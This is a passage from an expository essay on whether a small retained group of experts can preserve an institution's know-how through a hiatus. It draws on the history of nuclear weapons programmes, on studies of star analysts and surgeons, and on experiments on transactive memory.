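The cadre that best preserves distributed knowledge may therefore be bad at preserving coordination. If the benefits office keeps the best official from each of ten teams, it covers ten specialisms but may not keep any two people who are used to working together. Keeping one whole team of ten would preserve up to 45 working pairs but lose whatever only the other teams knew. A sensible compromise depends on where the work needs the most cooperation. If the hardest claims pass back and forth between the medical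 and legal teams, two people from each who have often worked together may be more useful than the four best individuals in the office.

The claim that coordination is a form of group know-how would be in doubt if new teams did as well as established ones from the first day, given equally skilled members and the same tools and instructions. Experiments on transactive memory, a group's shared system for dividing up knowledge and knowing who knows what, come close to making this comparison. A new team's poor start would not by itself confirm the claim, because its members might still be learning the procedure. A better test compares the new team with people who know the procedure equally well and have practised it together.

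A skill can lose its currency because the person gets rusty or because the standard for doing the job well changes. In *Skills*, Nelson and Winter are fairly optimistic about rustiness. They say that what remains of the skill in a person's brain usually helps more than any handbook, and that the person needs renewed practice and constructive criticism. They generalise from everyday experience and give no measurements. If they are right, retained officials could keep up much of their individual skill by working through old claims, provided that somebody competent criticised their decisions.

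Officials can't learn from old claims how the standard has changed. They learn that by deciding new claims and seeing how claimants, colleagues and appeal judges react. Only continued real work can fully protect a cadre from falling behind the standard, and the work has to be varied enough, because officials who decided only simple claims during the hiatus could forget how to handle difficult ones.

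The hypothesis about currency would be wrong if people who had been away for years could, without retraining, decide new claims as well as current staff. Testing both groups on old and new claims would help distinguish the two sorts of decline. Returning officials who did badly on both would probably be rusty, while those who did badly only on new claims would probably have missed a change in the standard. Ideally, researchers would also have test results from before the officials left, because those who left may have been less able to begin with.

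In a complete hiatus, nobody is still doing the work, so the cadre has no working group to fall behind or be compared with. Its members can still get rusty, and the law and the public's expectations can still change. Researchers would have to compare the cadre with a similar office elsewhere that had kept going.

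## What does the history of nuclear weapons show about relying on a few experts?

An institution can hardly dismiss most of its staff to find out what the rest can do, but nuclear weapons programmes offer a rough substitute for that experiment. Several countries tried to repeat what one American organisation had done. One of them had about twenty of that organisation's former staff, and another had only its documents. In a 1995 paper, later a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi asked how much of the necessary skill was tacit and whether it could die out. They examined the wartime American project, weapons designers' accounts of their own work, and how later national programmes fared.

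### The wartime estimates

The physicists who planned the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, expected it to be small. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up plans for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer raised the number only slightly. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the weapon would be easy to design once others had produced the material for it.

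Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Some of the growth came from an extra stage of production that the laboratory had taken on, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of it to engineering work that the physicists had thought simple. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that technological skill had proved as important as nuclear physics. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists, for example, because they were good at handling tiny samples.

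The planners were among the best physicists in the world, but they underestimated how much of the job lay outside physics. An institution that asks its leading experts which colleagues it can spare may get similarly bad advice. The comparison is not exact, because the planners were predicting work that nobody had ever done. Officials in a running office can watch one another work, though each of them sees only part of the office.

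The staff numbered 3,000, but that does not show how many of them knew something essential. For weeks a group of women, many of them married to the scientists, worked through calculations on mechanical calculators, with one adding, another multiplying and another cubing. The project needed their labour, but it could have taught other people to do the same work fairly quickly, and computers soon took it over.

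Individual experts sometimes made a great difference. When the theorists at Los Alamos took up a problem in a branch of physics they knew less well, their work was at first too formal. They reportedly gained most of their intuitive understanding from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced visitor from Britain. This gives some support to the idea of retaining a few outstanding people, but Taylor's advice was valuable partly because Los Alamos had so many capable people to act on it.

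### What the designers said about judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and its rival Livermore, about how designers worked, keeping to unclassified matters. By the late 1980s the work had become fairly routine, and some staff found it dull. Designers relied on computer programs that were typically 100,000 to a million lines long, which might suggest that they needed little tacit knowledge.

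The designers disagreed, saying that every program was an approximation and that they needed judgement to know when to trust it. Test results almost never matched the predictions exactly, and designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook that would make all this knowledge explicit, but found he couldn't because the subject was "too dynamic".

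A new designer with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy, forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos, and said they were the only people who understood nuclear explosions.

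The interviews also show how much the fifty people who understood the work depended on others. A government that kept only those fifty might therefore not have preserved the know-how, even though these figures make that option look attractive.

Nuclear weapons designers depended on one another. No design went into production without intensive review by colleagues, and younger designers took their results to older ones who had seen many tests. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty would reach a full test, and that he had seen men in tears over how their ideas were received. What MacKenzie and Spinardi call judgement therefore came partly from argument among experts, and a group of retained experts would need enough members to keep that argument going.

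Designers and production workers also depended on each other. The documents were never exact enough to reproduce a product from, so production workers learned to fill the gaps. When they found a nick or a scratch on a part, they sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. At Livermore in the late 1980s, designers handled between 150 and 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

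Finally, designers needed regular tests to correct their judgement. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Older interviewees remembered that people trusted their calculations more during those years, especially after some senior colleagues left. One recalled that the young staff "really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

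The interviewees were recalling events from thirty years earlier, but the test result does not depend on their memories. The result suggests that a hiatus can make experts overconfident as well as rusty. Experts who decide no real cases during a hiatus get no bad results, so they may be more confident at the end of it than at the start.

### Britain's twenty veterans

Britain came closest to trying to rely on a few retained experts. During the war it had sent a scientific mission to Los Alamos. Counts of its members range from 19 to two dozen, the figure given for Ferenc Szasz's history, *British scientists and the Manhattan Project* (1992). Several played central roles, and the members worked in many of the laboratory's divisions. An institution that wanted twenty people to cover as many specialities as possible might choose a similar group.

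An American law of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the written records stayed at Los Alamos. When the British government began its own programme in 1947, former members of the mission helped write a working manual from memory. They hoped it would let Britain copy the American weapon without repeating all the work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs remembered the most, because he had been passing the same information to the Soviet Union. Unlike his colleagues, he had also taken written material from the laboratory.

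Even so, the copy took five years, compared with about three for the original. The veterans could list the components, explain the principle and describe what the finished product should be like, but they had only patchy knowledge of how to make it. The new team had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still in America, and it ran into practical problems even in areas where the veterans felt confident. The women on the production side had to practise and perfect techniques that were often newly invented. In the last year, the team was still solving serious problems at the last minute.

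The team also departed somewhat from the American design. In 1950 its leader, William Penney, reluctantly altered the design because the British thought one American practice unsafe, and in 1951 the team altered it again. The organisation also grew far beyond its original plan. In 1944 officials had imagined a post-war research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for all atomic work. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

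A rough calculation shows why the veterans' knowledge was likely to have gaps. If 30 of the 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos knew how to do a particular task, a random group of 20 would have had only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them. The mission did better than a random group on the central scientific questions, because it included leading scientists. It probably did no better on workshop techniques, and may have done worse.

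Still, the British case is an imperfect test of whether a few experts can preserve know-how. Britain had less money than the United States and had to produce the material for the weapon as well as design it. Other parts of the British state had different priorities and were slow to release skilled staff. These obstacles would have delayed the programme even if the veterans had known everything. But the veterans had been away from Los Alamos for only a year or two when the programme began, so their skills had little time to go stale, and the gaps in their knowledge are mainly evidence of how knowledge was distributed among people.

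The case also gives some grounds for optimism. The first British test succeeded, and the veterans made up at most about one in fifty of the people working on the weapon. A small cadre can evidently help to found a much larger organisation, but it needs a government willing to recruit the other staff and pay for years of relearning.

### The Soviet attempt to copy from documents

By contrast, no Soviet scientist had worked on the American project, and nobody from that project joined the Soviet programme. But Fuchs had supplied a detailed diagram and description, which the programme's scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, and a few trusted colleagues received in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying would be safer.

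The copy took four years. Khariton later said that the information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet staff had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". When he asked for 70 people for the new design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The engineering seems to have caused more trouble than the physics, and in 1948 the programme brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to lead the engineering work.

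The Soviet Union, with the spy's documents, took slightly less time than Britain did with the veterans. This is weak evidence that documents are more useful than veterans, because there are only two cases and Stalin gave the work enormous priority and could mobilise a whole economy for it. The similarities are more informative. Both countries knew what they were trying to build, and both had to create a large organisation and work out its methods afresh.

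The historian Dennis reached a similar conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article for the CIA's journal. He writes that Britain and the Soviet Union reinvented the tacit knowledge more than they imported it. He thinks a programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will not usually stop. Dennis draws on MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

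He also gives a case in which one person was enough. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed unless they had help from a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence. Merle Tuve, one of the leading experimental physicists of the time, brought in a graduate of Lawrence's laboratory to make sure his own machine would work. Like the TEA laser and the sapphire measurement, the cyclotron was a single piece of apparatus, so a person who had built one had probably seen most of the job, whereas nobody at Los Alamos had seen most of the work that went into the weapon.

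MacKenzie and Spinardi give enough information to compare the five best-documented programmes.

| Programme | Help from earlier programmes | Years to first test | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | None existed | 3 | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | A spy's detailed description, but no former staff | 4 | Many times the 70 first requested |
| Britain, 1947–52 | About 20 former Los Alamos staff and a manual written from memory | 5 | More than 1,000 on the weapon |
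| France, 1955–60 | No known contact with earlier designers | 5 | More than 750 in 1957, and three times as many two years later |
| China, about 1955–64 | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with design | About 9 | Several hundred thousand across the whole effort |

The staff figures count different things, so they cannot show how many people a programme needs. For example, the French figure leaves out the people who produced the material, while the Chinese figure includes tens of thousands of peasants who looked for uranium. The table does show that no country managed with a small group, whatever help it had, and that none was quicker than the first country.

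The American laboratory at Livermore opened in 1952 with a core of about forty people from Berkeley, very few of whom had designed a weapon. They had formal access to everything written at Los Alamos, and the government already had the material they needed. Their first two tests failed embarrassingly, their third was a disappointment, and they had no success until 1955. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures may have been due as much to ambition as to inexperience. Relations between the laboratories were also bad, which made it harder for Livermore's staff to learn in person what the documents left out.

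However, every overseas programme seems to have succeeded at its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. If the skill could be learned only from people who already had it, France and China should have failed.

### The uninvention thesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the tacit knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons might disappear if everyone stopped designing and making them for long enough, perhaps two generations. People would then have to reinvent the weapons, even with the old documents and diagrams in front of them. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this loss *uninvention*, which people often say is impossible because the knowledge will always exist. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without making them impossible.

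*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part. Any institution that gives up a function could similarly lose more than skills during the hiatus. It could also lose its suppliers, budget and legal powers, and retaining a few experts would not preserve these.

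MacKenzie and Spinardi give several reasons for caution about their own evidence.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say that their judgement would decline without tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have gained from saying that their programs were enough. This is a fairly good answer, though all these people had learned their trade in the same two laboratories. Most had also worked on sophisticated weapons in which small errors mattered a great deal, and a less demanding product might need less judgement.

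Most nuclear weapons programmes had to produce fissile material as well as design the weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The time also depended on how urgently each government wanted the weapon and how much it would spend. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how many years design takes.

People in later programmes also knew that the task was possible, which made governments willing to pay for it and let scientists concentrate on fewer approaches. An institution reviving one of its own functions would have this advantage even if it had retained nobody, because everyone would know that the old staff had done the job. Some of the skills could also come from elsewhere. The civilian nuclear industry trains people in related work, and Dennis points out that many American physicists of the 1930s had learned practical electronics from amateur radio. Anyone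 reopening a closed benefits office could similarly recruit from insurers, hospitals and advice charities.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from other disciplines, which a metallurgist might have found in a textbook. They think the historical record is against this, but historians had not studied it with that question in mind. The answer matters less for a retained cadre than for their thesis about tacit knowledge, because physicists who lacked a metallurgist's knowledge would have been stuck whether it was tacit or explicit.

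### Transactional knowledge at Los Alamos

MacKenzie and Spinardi also foresaw a slower, unintended loss. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the designers who had learned from tests would eventually retire. In 1993, 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them feared that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". Another senior figure imagined an inspection team, twenty years later, finding that a stored weapon looked different and phoning the laboratory's experts, whose answer might not be reliable.

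Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, discussed the uninvention thesis in 2007, when the laboratory had gone fifteen years without a nuclear test. Its main task was then *stockpile stewardship*, the American programme for keeping existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Staff inspect stored weapons, a practice they call surveillance, and use experiments and computer simulations to judge whether any changes matter.

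Sims found that weapons expertise was spread across many specialities, of which design was only one. Different specialist groups also had to work together, and he calls the largely tacit skill they use to settle technical questions *transactional knowledge*.

The reports about scratched parts suggest what such a skill might include. A production worker has to know which scratches a designer would want to hear about. The designer has to know how far to rely on the worker's description and when to ask for more. Both could be excellent at their own jobs and still handle these exchanges badly. In the benefits office, an official who knows the law thoroughly and a medical adviser who knows the illness could still waste weeks if the official did not know how to ask a question the adviser could answer.

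According to Sims, the working relationship between designers and engineers at Los Alamos decayed, and the two groups relearned it when they worked on a new project. This is better evidence about coordination than anything in the British case. Britain's veterans lacked whole areas of knowledge, so one cannot tell how much of their difficulty came from the loss of old working relationships. Los Alamos still employed both groups, and they still had their offices and records, but this was not enough to preserve their way of working together. Some individuals must have left over the years, which may explain part of the decay.

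The relearning is also encouraging. Designers and engineers could rebuild their relationship because the laboratory still employed both and gave them something to build together. If it had kept only designers, they would have had no engineers to relearn it with.

Sims also argues that knowledge changed through surveillance work after testing stopped, rather than simply disappearing. People who inspect ageing weapons have to answer questions that were less pressing when the laboratories regularly replaced old designs with new ones, and they learn from doing so. On this view, the laboratory of 2007 had lost some of its old knowledge and gained some that the designers of the 1980s had not needed.

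After testing ended, the laboratory went on working with real weapons and real problems, so stockpile stewardship is better described as continued practice of a different kind than as the hiatus the uninvention thesis assumes. There may have been a hiatus in the skill of designing and testing new weapons. But because other work continued, stewardship is little evidence of how a few experts would fare with no practice at all. Particular skills can also vanish in an organisation that keeps working, as when American plants lost the ability to make a material known as Fogbank.

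Sims worked for the laboratory he was describing, which gave him unusual access but makes his account less independent. A harder problem is that, without nuclear tests, nobody can fully check whether the laboratory's new knowledge is as good as its staff believe. Staff were also confident during the moratorium that began in 1958, until a test showed how wrong they had been about ageing. Under stewardship, the laboratories have far better computers and experiments than they had then, so the same mistake is less likely. But people who have replaced one kind of practice with another cannot assume they could return to the old one.

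### Keeping only the leading designers

If the United States had kept only its fifty good designers at the end of the 1980s and dismissed everyone else who worked on weapons, the decision would have had some merit. A designer took up to ten years to train, so design was among the slowest skills to replace. Fifty designers were probably also enough to criticise one another's proposals and teach newcomers.

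But they would have been in much the same position as Britain's veterans. They could have said what the product should be like and why it worked, but would have found that they did not know how people made it. They would have had no reports from production plants to answer and no engineers to argue with. If they also had no tests or surveillance, nothing would have corrected their judgement, and they might have become more confident as it got worse.

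A mixed cadre of the same size might do better. It could include perhaps fifteen designers, and engineers, inspectors and production workers who were used to working with them. It would have less design judgement than the group of fifty and would still lack many specialised techniques, but it would keep some of the working relationships that nobody can write down. Its members could also show recruits how designers and engineers reach decisions together.

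Such a group would also need real work to do together. Stewardship gave Los Alamos a continuing reason to inspect weapons, but its designers and engineers still lost some of their ability to work with each other until a new project required it. The benefits office would do better to keep a few officials along with a medical adviser, a lawyer and a clerk, rather than ten senior officials who are consulted now and then. It would also need to give them a steady supply of difficult new claims that they could settle only by working together.

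## How well do experts work once they are separated from their colleagues?

The nuclear weapons programmes differed in funding and urgency as well as staff, so we can't tell from them how much worse experts perform without their colleagues. Researchers have measured this more directly in stock analysis and heart surgery, where the same person often works in more than one place and public records show how well they do. Psychologists have also run experiments in which they break up small groups.

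### Star analysts who changed banks

Analysts at investment banks study companies and advise investors which shares to buy. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks professional money managers to score analysts on qualities such as their earnings forecasts, their industry knowledge and how easy they are to reach, then names the top four in each industry. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) studied the 1,052 analysts from 78 banks who appeared in these rankings between 1988 and 1996, and called them stars. Fewer than 5 per cent of American analysts were ranked in 1996.

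An analyst who moves to another bank usually covers the same industry for the same clients, often still in New York, but has new colleagues, data and sales staff. If success depended only on personal skill, moving should make little difference to an analyst's ranking. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85 per cent believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

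Judging by their rankings, analysts seem to do worse after leaving their colleagues. According to Groysberg and colleagues, 46 per cent did poorly in the year after a move. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later. The size of the fall depended on where the analyst went.

| Move | Share of analysts who moved | What happened to performance |
|---|---|---|
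| Between banks with similar capabilities | 57% | Fell for two years, then recovered |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often no fall, but no improvement |

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, report that the decline in performance was especially large for analysts who moved alone. Those who took teammates with them showed no significant decline, either immediately or over the longer term. These teams could include salespeople and traders as well as other analysts, which gives some support to retaining a mixed group instead of individual stars.

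One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank described spending three days trying to get information from a company, when an assistant at Merrill would have had it in less than an hour. The analyst could still interpret the information as well as before, but no longer had a colleague who knew how to get it.

Analysts choose when to move, and banks choose whom to hire, so the analysts who moved may differ from those who stayed. Many probably moved at their peak and would have slipped down the rankings anyway. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because analysts who moved with a team should then have slipped too. But an analyst who can bring a team may also be unusually well regarded, or may have persuaded the new bank to provide unusually good support. About 65 per cent of the analysts had left their new banks within five years, so some of the lasting decline may be due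 to later moves.

The decline also has causes other than lost know-how. New colleagues often resented the star's pay and withheld information. A retained cadre would not usually face such treatment, and it would keep the institution's records and reputation, which an analyst who changes firms leaves behind. But a cadre may have hardly any colleagues left, whereas an analyst joins a working department.

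Taking a large team along did not guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its share-trading business took 70 professionals with him to County NatWest. The move kept many colleagues together, but without the rest of Drexel's organisation. Most of the stars among them had left within two years because they could not rebuild their business at the new firm.

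Most of the analysts, however, kept much of their performance. One who specialised in international oil shares fell from first to third in his industry after moving from Salomon Brothers to Morgan Stanley. That is a real loss for someone paid to be the best, but most analysts never come close to third place. A government might accept a fall of this size if it needed a retained official to be competent rather than the best in the country.

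### Surgeons who worked at several hospitals

One problem with studying people who change jobs is that they also learn or age over time. Huckman and Pisano avoided this in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003) by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals at about the same time. They later published the research as *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006).

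The working paper covers every coronary bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a coronary bypass, a surgeon grafts a section of vein or artery around a blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. Most of the surgeons were contractors, and in a typical quarter about 30 per cent of them operated at two or more hospitals. The anaesthetists, nurses and technicians usually worked for a single hospital, so a surgeon who operated at two hospitals worked with a different team at each.

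The researchers measured performance by the proportion of patients who died in hospital. Good surgeons may attract sicker patients, so Pennsylvania's health agency adjusted each surgeon's death rate for the condition of the patients before surgery:

adjusted death rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate

For example, suppose 4 per cent of a surgeon's patients died, when 5 per cent of patients in their condition would normally have died. If the statewide rate was 3 per cent, the surgeon's adjusted rate would be 4/5 of that, or 2.4 per cent.

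Huckman and Pisano wanted to separate three influences on a patient's chances: the surgeon's skill, which moves with the surgeon; the quality of the hospital, which benefits every surgeon there; and anything specific to the pairing of the two. Their statistical model controlled for the patient's condition and for the surgeon's and hospital's earlier death rates. It also included the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, with separate counts for the same hospital and for other hospitals. If a surgeon's skill were fully portable, ten extra operations elsewhere would help as much as ten at the same hospital.

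The benefit of surgeons' recent practice did not seem to carry over fully from one hospital to another. In the basic model, ten more recent operations at the same hospital reduced the odds of a patient's death by about 10 per cent, while ten more elsewhere reduced them by less than 1 per cent. The second estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes a benefit almost as large as the first. But the difference between the two was statistically significant, and remained so in a model that allowed for fixed differences between hospitals.

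Surgeons might do better at hospitals where they operate often because they know the staff and equipment. Established surgical teams can often operate with very little talking. But a surgeon who brings in many patients may also have the influence to demand the best nurses. When the researchers adjusted for this, using each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses as a rough measure of influence, practice at the same hospital still helped, but the difference between its effect and that of practice elsewhere was no longer clearly significant. The abstract of the published version, which the blog Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

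Patients and referring doctors might also favor the hospital where a surgeon gets better results. Counting operations from the previous quarter guards against the simplest form of this problem, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a surgeon always worked better with one team. Huckman and Pisano acknowledge that they can't tell whether team members were compatible from the start or learned to work together. If a pair's success depends on compatibility, an institution that breaks up the pair for a hiatus may do lasting damage. If the two learned to work together, they could probably learn to work with other people.

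The loss was also fairly small. Surgeons who divided their time between hospitals had an average adjusted death rate of 3.35 per cent, against 3.01 per cent for those who worked at one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that a typical surgeon who did 60 per cent of their operations at one hospital would lower their death rate from 3.00 to 2.68 per cent by doing all of them there. If every surgeon in Pennsylvania had done this, about 12 of the state's roughly 600 deaths a year would have been prevented. Those deaths are well worth preventing, but the small difference also means that surgeons kept most of their skill when they worked with a less familiar team. They all had a complete team, however, and could not have operated without any nurses or anaesthetists.

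### How transactive memory works

Transactive memory, a group's shared system for knowing who knows what, is one explanation for why experts do better with familiar colleagues. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues introduced the idea in the 1980s to explain how couples divide the work of remembering, and other researchers then applied it to work groups.

Suppose three officials in the invented benefits office begin working together. At first each has to guess what the others know, perhaps from their previous jobs. After a few weeks they have noticed that one of them understands heart disease and another is good at law. They give a new court ruling to the colleague who is good at law, and the other two do not read it closely. When a claim depends on the ruling, they ask that colleague about it. As they keep asking, that colleague learns more law and the others need to know less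 of it.

Lewis and Herndon (2011) explain in *Transactive Memory Systems* that this system has two parts. The *structure* is what each member knows, including what they all know about one another. The *processes* are how they pass on new information, store it and retrieve it. Each part changes the other. Members can also combine what they know to work out something none of them knew before, which is one way a group's know-how can exceed that of its members.

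Transactive memory is difficult to observe directly, so researchers usually look for three signs of it:

- **Specialisation:** members know different things.
- **Credibility:** members trust one another's expertise enough to rely on it.
- **Coordination:** members work together smoothly, with little confusion about who does what.

A widely used questionnaire tests whether a group has a transactive memory system, in which members rely on each other for different knowledge. It has five items each on specialization, trust in each other's knowledge, and coordination. Lewis and Herndon warn that these three are signs of the system, not its components, and that no one of them is enough to show that it exists. For example, a removal crew might coordinate very well when carrying a piano downstairs even if all its members know the same things.

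The theory does not require a group mind, so Turner could accept it as readily as Collins could. It is also close to what Sims calls transactional knowledge.

Transactive memory makes a group more efficient but also makes its members more dependent on one another. If the official who is good at law leaves, the other two lose more than they would if all three had studied the ruling, because they relied on being able to ask that official. Breaking up an institution's best-organised team could therefore do the most damage.

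### Training together and training apart

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) ran the experiment that established the idea for work groups. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and some alone. A week later, everyone worked in a group of three. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, and those who had trained alone joined new groups. Each group recalled the assembly procedure and then built a radio.

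The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues also analysed videotapes of the groups at work and concluded that training together had helped mainly by developing the group's transactive memory, rather than through other social effects.

This comes close to a fair test of coordination, but it does not show that the benefit depends on particular people, because practice in a group might simply make someone better at teamwork. *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Kush, 2016) reports that in a later experiment by Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, the benefits did not carry over when individuals switched to other groups. So at least some of what they had gained was useful only with the colleagues they had trained with.

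In a more encouraging experiment, Moreland and Myaskovsky told the members of some groups what their colleagues were good at, without having them train together. According to Kush, these groups did as well as groups that had trained together. Much of what the radio groups had learned about one another was therefore relational knowledge, in Collins's terms, which somebody could have written down. An institution could similarly keep an honest record of who is good at what. The record would have to be much more detailed than a list of job titles, and most offices involve far more specialities than a radio does.

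### What happens when most of a group stays

The experiments described so far compare groups that stay together with groups that do not. A retained cadre falls between the two, because some of the old members remain but must work with new people. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, tested a version of this situation in the laboratory.

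In one experiment, groups worked on an assembly task and developed a transactive memory. Some groups then had one member replaced by a newcomer, some stayed as they were, and others consisted entirely of people who had not worked together before. The groups with one newcomer did worse than both the unchanged groups and the wholly new ones, even though they had kept all but one of their original members.

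The remaining members kept their old division of labour. They expected the newcomer to do whatever the departed member had done, and tended to ignore the newcomer's own skills. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla build radios together. Ann does the wiring, Ben fits the parts to the board, and Carla remembers the order of the steps. Carla leaves, and Dev, who did the wiring in his last group, replaces her. If Ann and Ben expect Dev to do Carla's job, the group has two people who are good at wiring and nobody who knows the order of the steps. Three strangers would have had no old arrangement to follow, so they would probably have started by asking what each of them could do.

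Lewis and Herndon report that the poor results came from mistakes in how members passed information to one another and got it back, not from gaps in the group's knowledge. The old-timers still had their knowledge, and the newcomer had brought some, but the group used it badly.

Kush suggests that the old members may have been unwilling to reorganise because they had already put effort into their first arrangement. If so, the problem could be worse in a real office, where people may have spent twenty years settling who does what. If routines are truces, as Nelson and Winter describe them, changing who does what could also reopen old quarrels.

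Wholly new groups did better than groups that kept most of their old members, but the researchers formed the new groups by scrambling the membership of existing ones, so the members presumably knew the task already. An institution that restarts a function after a long hiatus has no such trained newcomers. If it kept nobody, its new staff would have no old habits to overcome, but they might also have no idea how to do the work. The experiment shows that retained members can hinder trained newcomers. It does not show whether keeping some members is better than keeping none when the newcomers are untrained.

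In a second study, Lewis and colleagues told the old-timers to think about the group's collective knowledge before they began the task. This prevented the harm. Lewis and Herndon report that the coached groups even did better than groups whose membership had not changed. A newcomer may bring useful knowledge that the old group lacked, and perhaps the group benefits once the others are willing to use it. But pausing to reflect might help any group, so this comparison is evidence about newcomers only if the unchanged groups also paused.

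Either way, the remedy took little effort and did not require retraining anybody or bringing back the departed member. This suggests that much of the damage came from a mistaken assumption, which people could correct once prompted to examine it. The result is less encouraging for know-how that nobody has noticed, such as the benefits office's post room routine.

### Later experiments on losing a member

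Later results are more mixed. Kush had 68 groups of three build an electrical circuit from 30 parts, including lights, motors and a chip that played music. Members trained together in half the groups and separately in the rest. After a practice round, half of the 68 groups lost a randomly chosen member and received a replacement who had trained alone. The groups then had ten minutes to build the circuit again.

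Groups that had trained together made nearly three fewer errors per circuit on average, and transactive memory again seemed to explain the difference. But replacing a member had no significant overall effect on errors or transactive memory. With only about 17 groups in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not refute the earlier finding. It does suggest that replacing one person does not always harm a group's performance.

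The groups' conversations may explain why. Groups that kept all their members did not usually discuss how the practice round had gone, but groups with a newcomer did, and so learned what each person was good at. The newcomer groups seem to have done on their own roughly what Lewis and colleagues had to tell their groups to do.

Changing roles also seemed to help. Among groups that had received a newcomer and had a weak or average transactive memory, those in which a member took on a different role made fewer errors. Changing roles made no difference where transactive memory was strong. Kush did not assign the changes but asked people about them afterwards, so the groups that reorganised might have been more capable to begin with.

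How a group communicates may also matter. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, had 109 groups of four work on problem-solving tasks. In some groups, members exchanged messages freely, while in others every message went through one central member. Half the groups had a member replaced partway through. Groups that communicated freely did better if they kept their members, while centralised groups did better if they received a newcomer.

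Argote and colleagues attribute this to how easily a newcomer can understand the arrangement. A group that communicates freely can adapt its methods to its particular members, but a newcomer can't see those methods and doesn't fit them. In a centralised group, the newcomer only has to know whom to write to. According to Kush's earlier account of the experiment, losing the central member was apparently no worse than losing anyone else. This may be because the position was so easy to take over.

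An institution that expects to lose staff could therefore prepare by routing work through a clear central point. But the centralised groups did worse than the others when nobody left. New ideas were also useful in the tasks, and newcomers are well placed to provide them. A benefits office mostly needs its officials to treat similar claims alike, so it might gain less from a newcomer's ideas.

However, good coordination can't replace a lost skill. Kush cites an experiment by Christian and colleagues in which groups that lost a less skilled member could still benefit from their transactive memory. Groups that lost a highly skilled member did badly whether their transactive memory was strong or weak. Knowing that only Carla understood the legal side of a claim may help her colleagues recognise what they are missing, but they still need another lawyer.

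Some groups also coordinate well with little shared history. Lewis and Herndon mention emergency response groups whose members and goals keep changing, and which lack the usual features of a developed transactive memory. Such groups suggest that an institution might be able to rely on people who are good at working with strangers, but it would be a mistake to count on this in work where members need years to learn one another's specialities.

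### Bringing recruits into a retained cadre

If the benefits office closed, kept ten officials and later hired 190 recruits, its situation would be almost the reverse of the experiments, in which one newcomer joined a group of old-timers. The veterans could not impose their old arrangement by outnumbering the recruits, but the recruits would probably defer to them because nobody else would know how the office used to work. The office might then recreate a division of labour that had suited the 190 officials who no longer worked there.

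The hiatus would also let skills decay, which none of these studies measured. The laboratory participants had learned their tasks within the previous hour or week. The analysts and surgeons had years of experience but kept working throughout, and the analysts who recovered after two years did so by doing the job every day. The studies therefore support the claim about coordination but provide very little evidence about how fast skill decays when people stop working.

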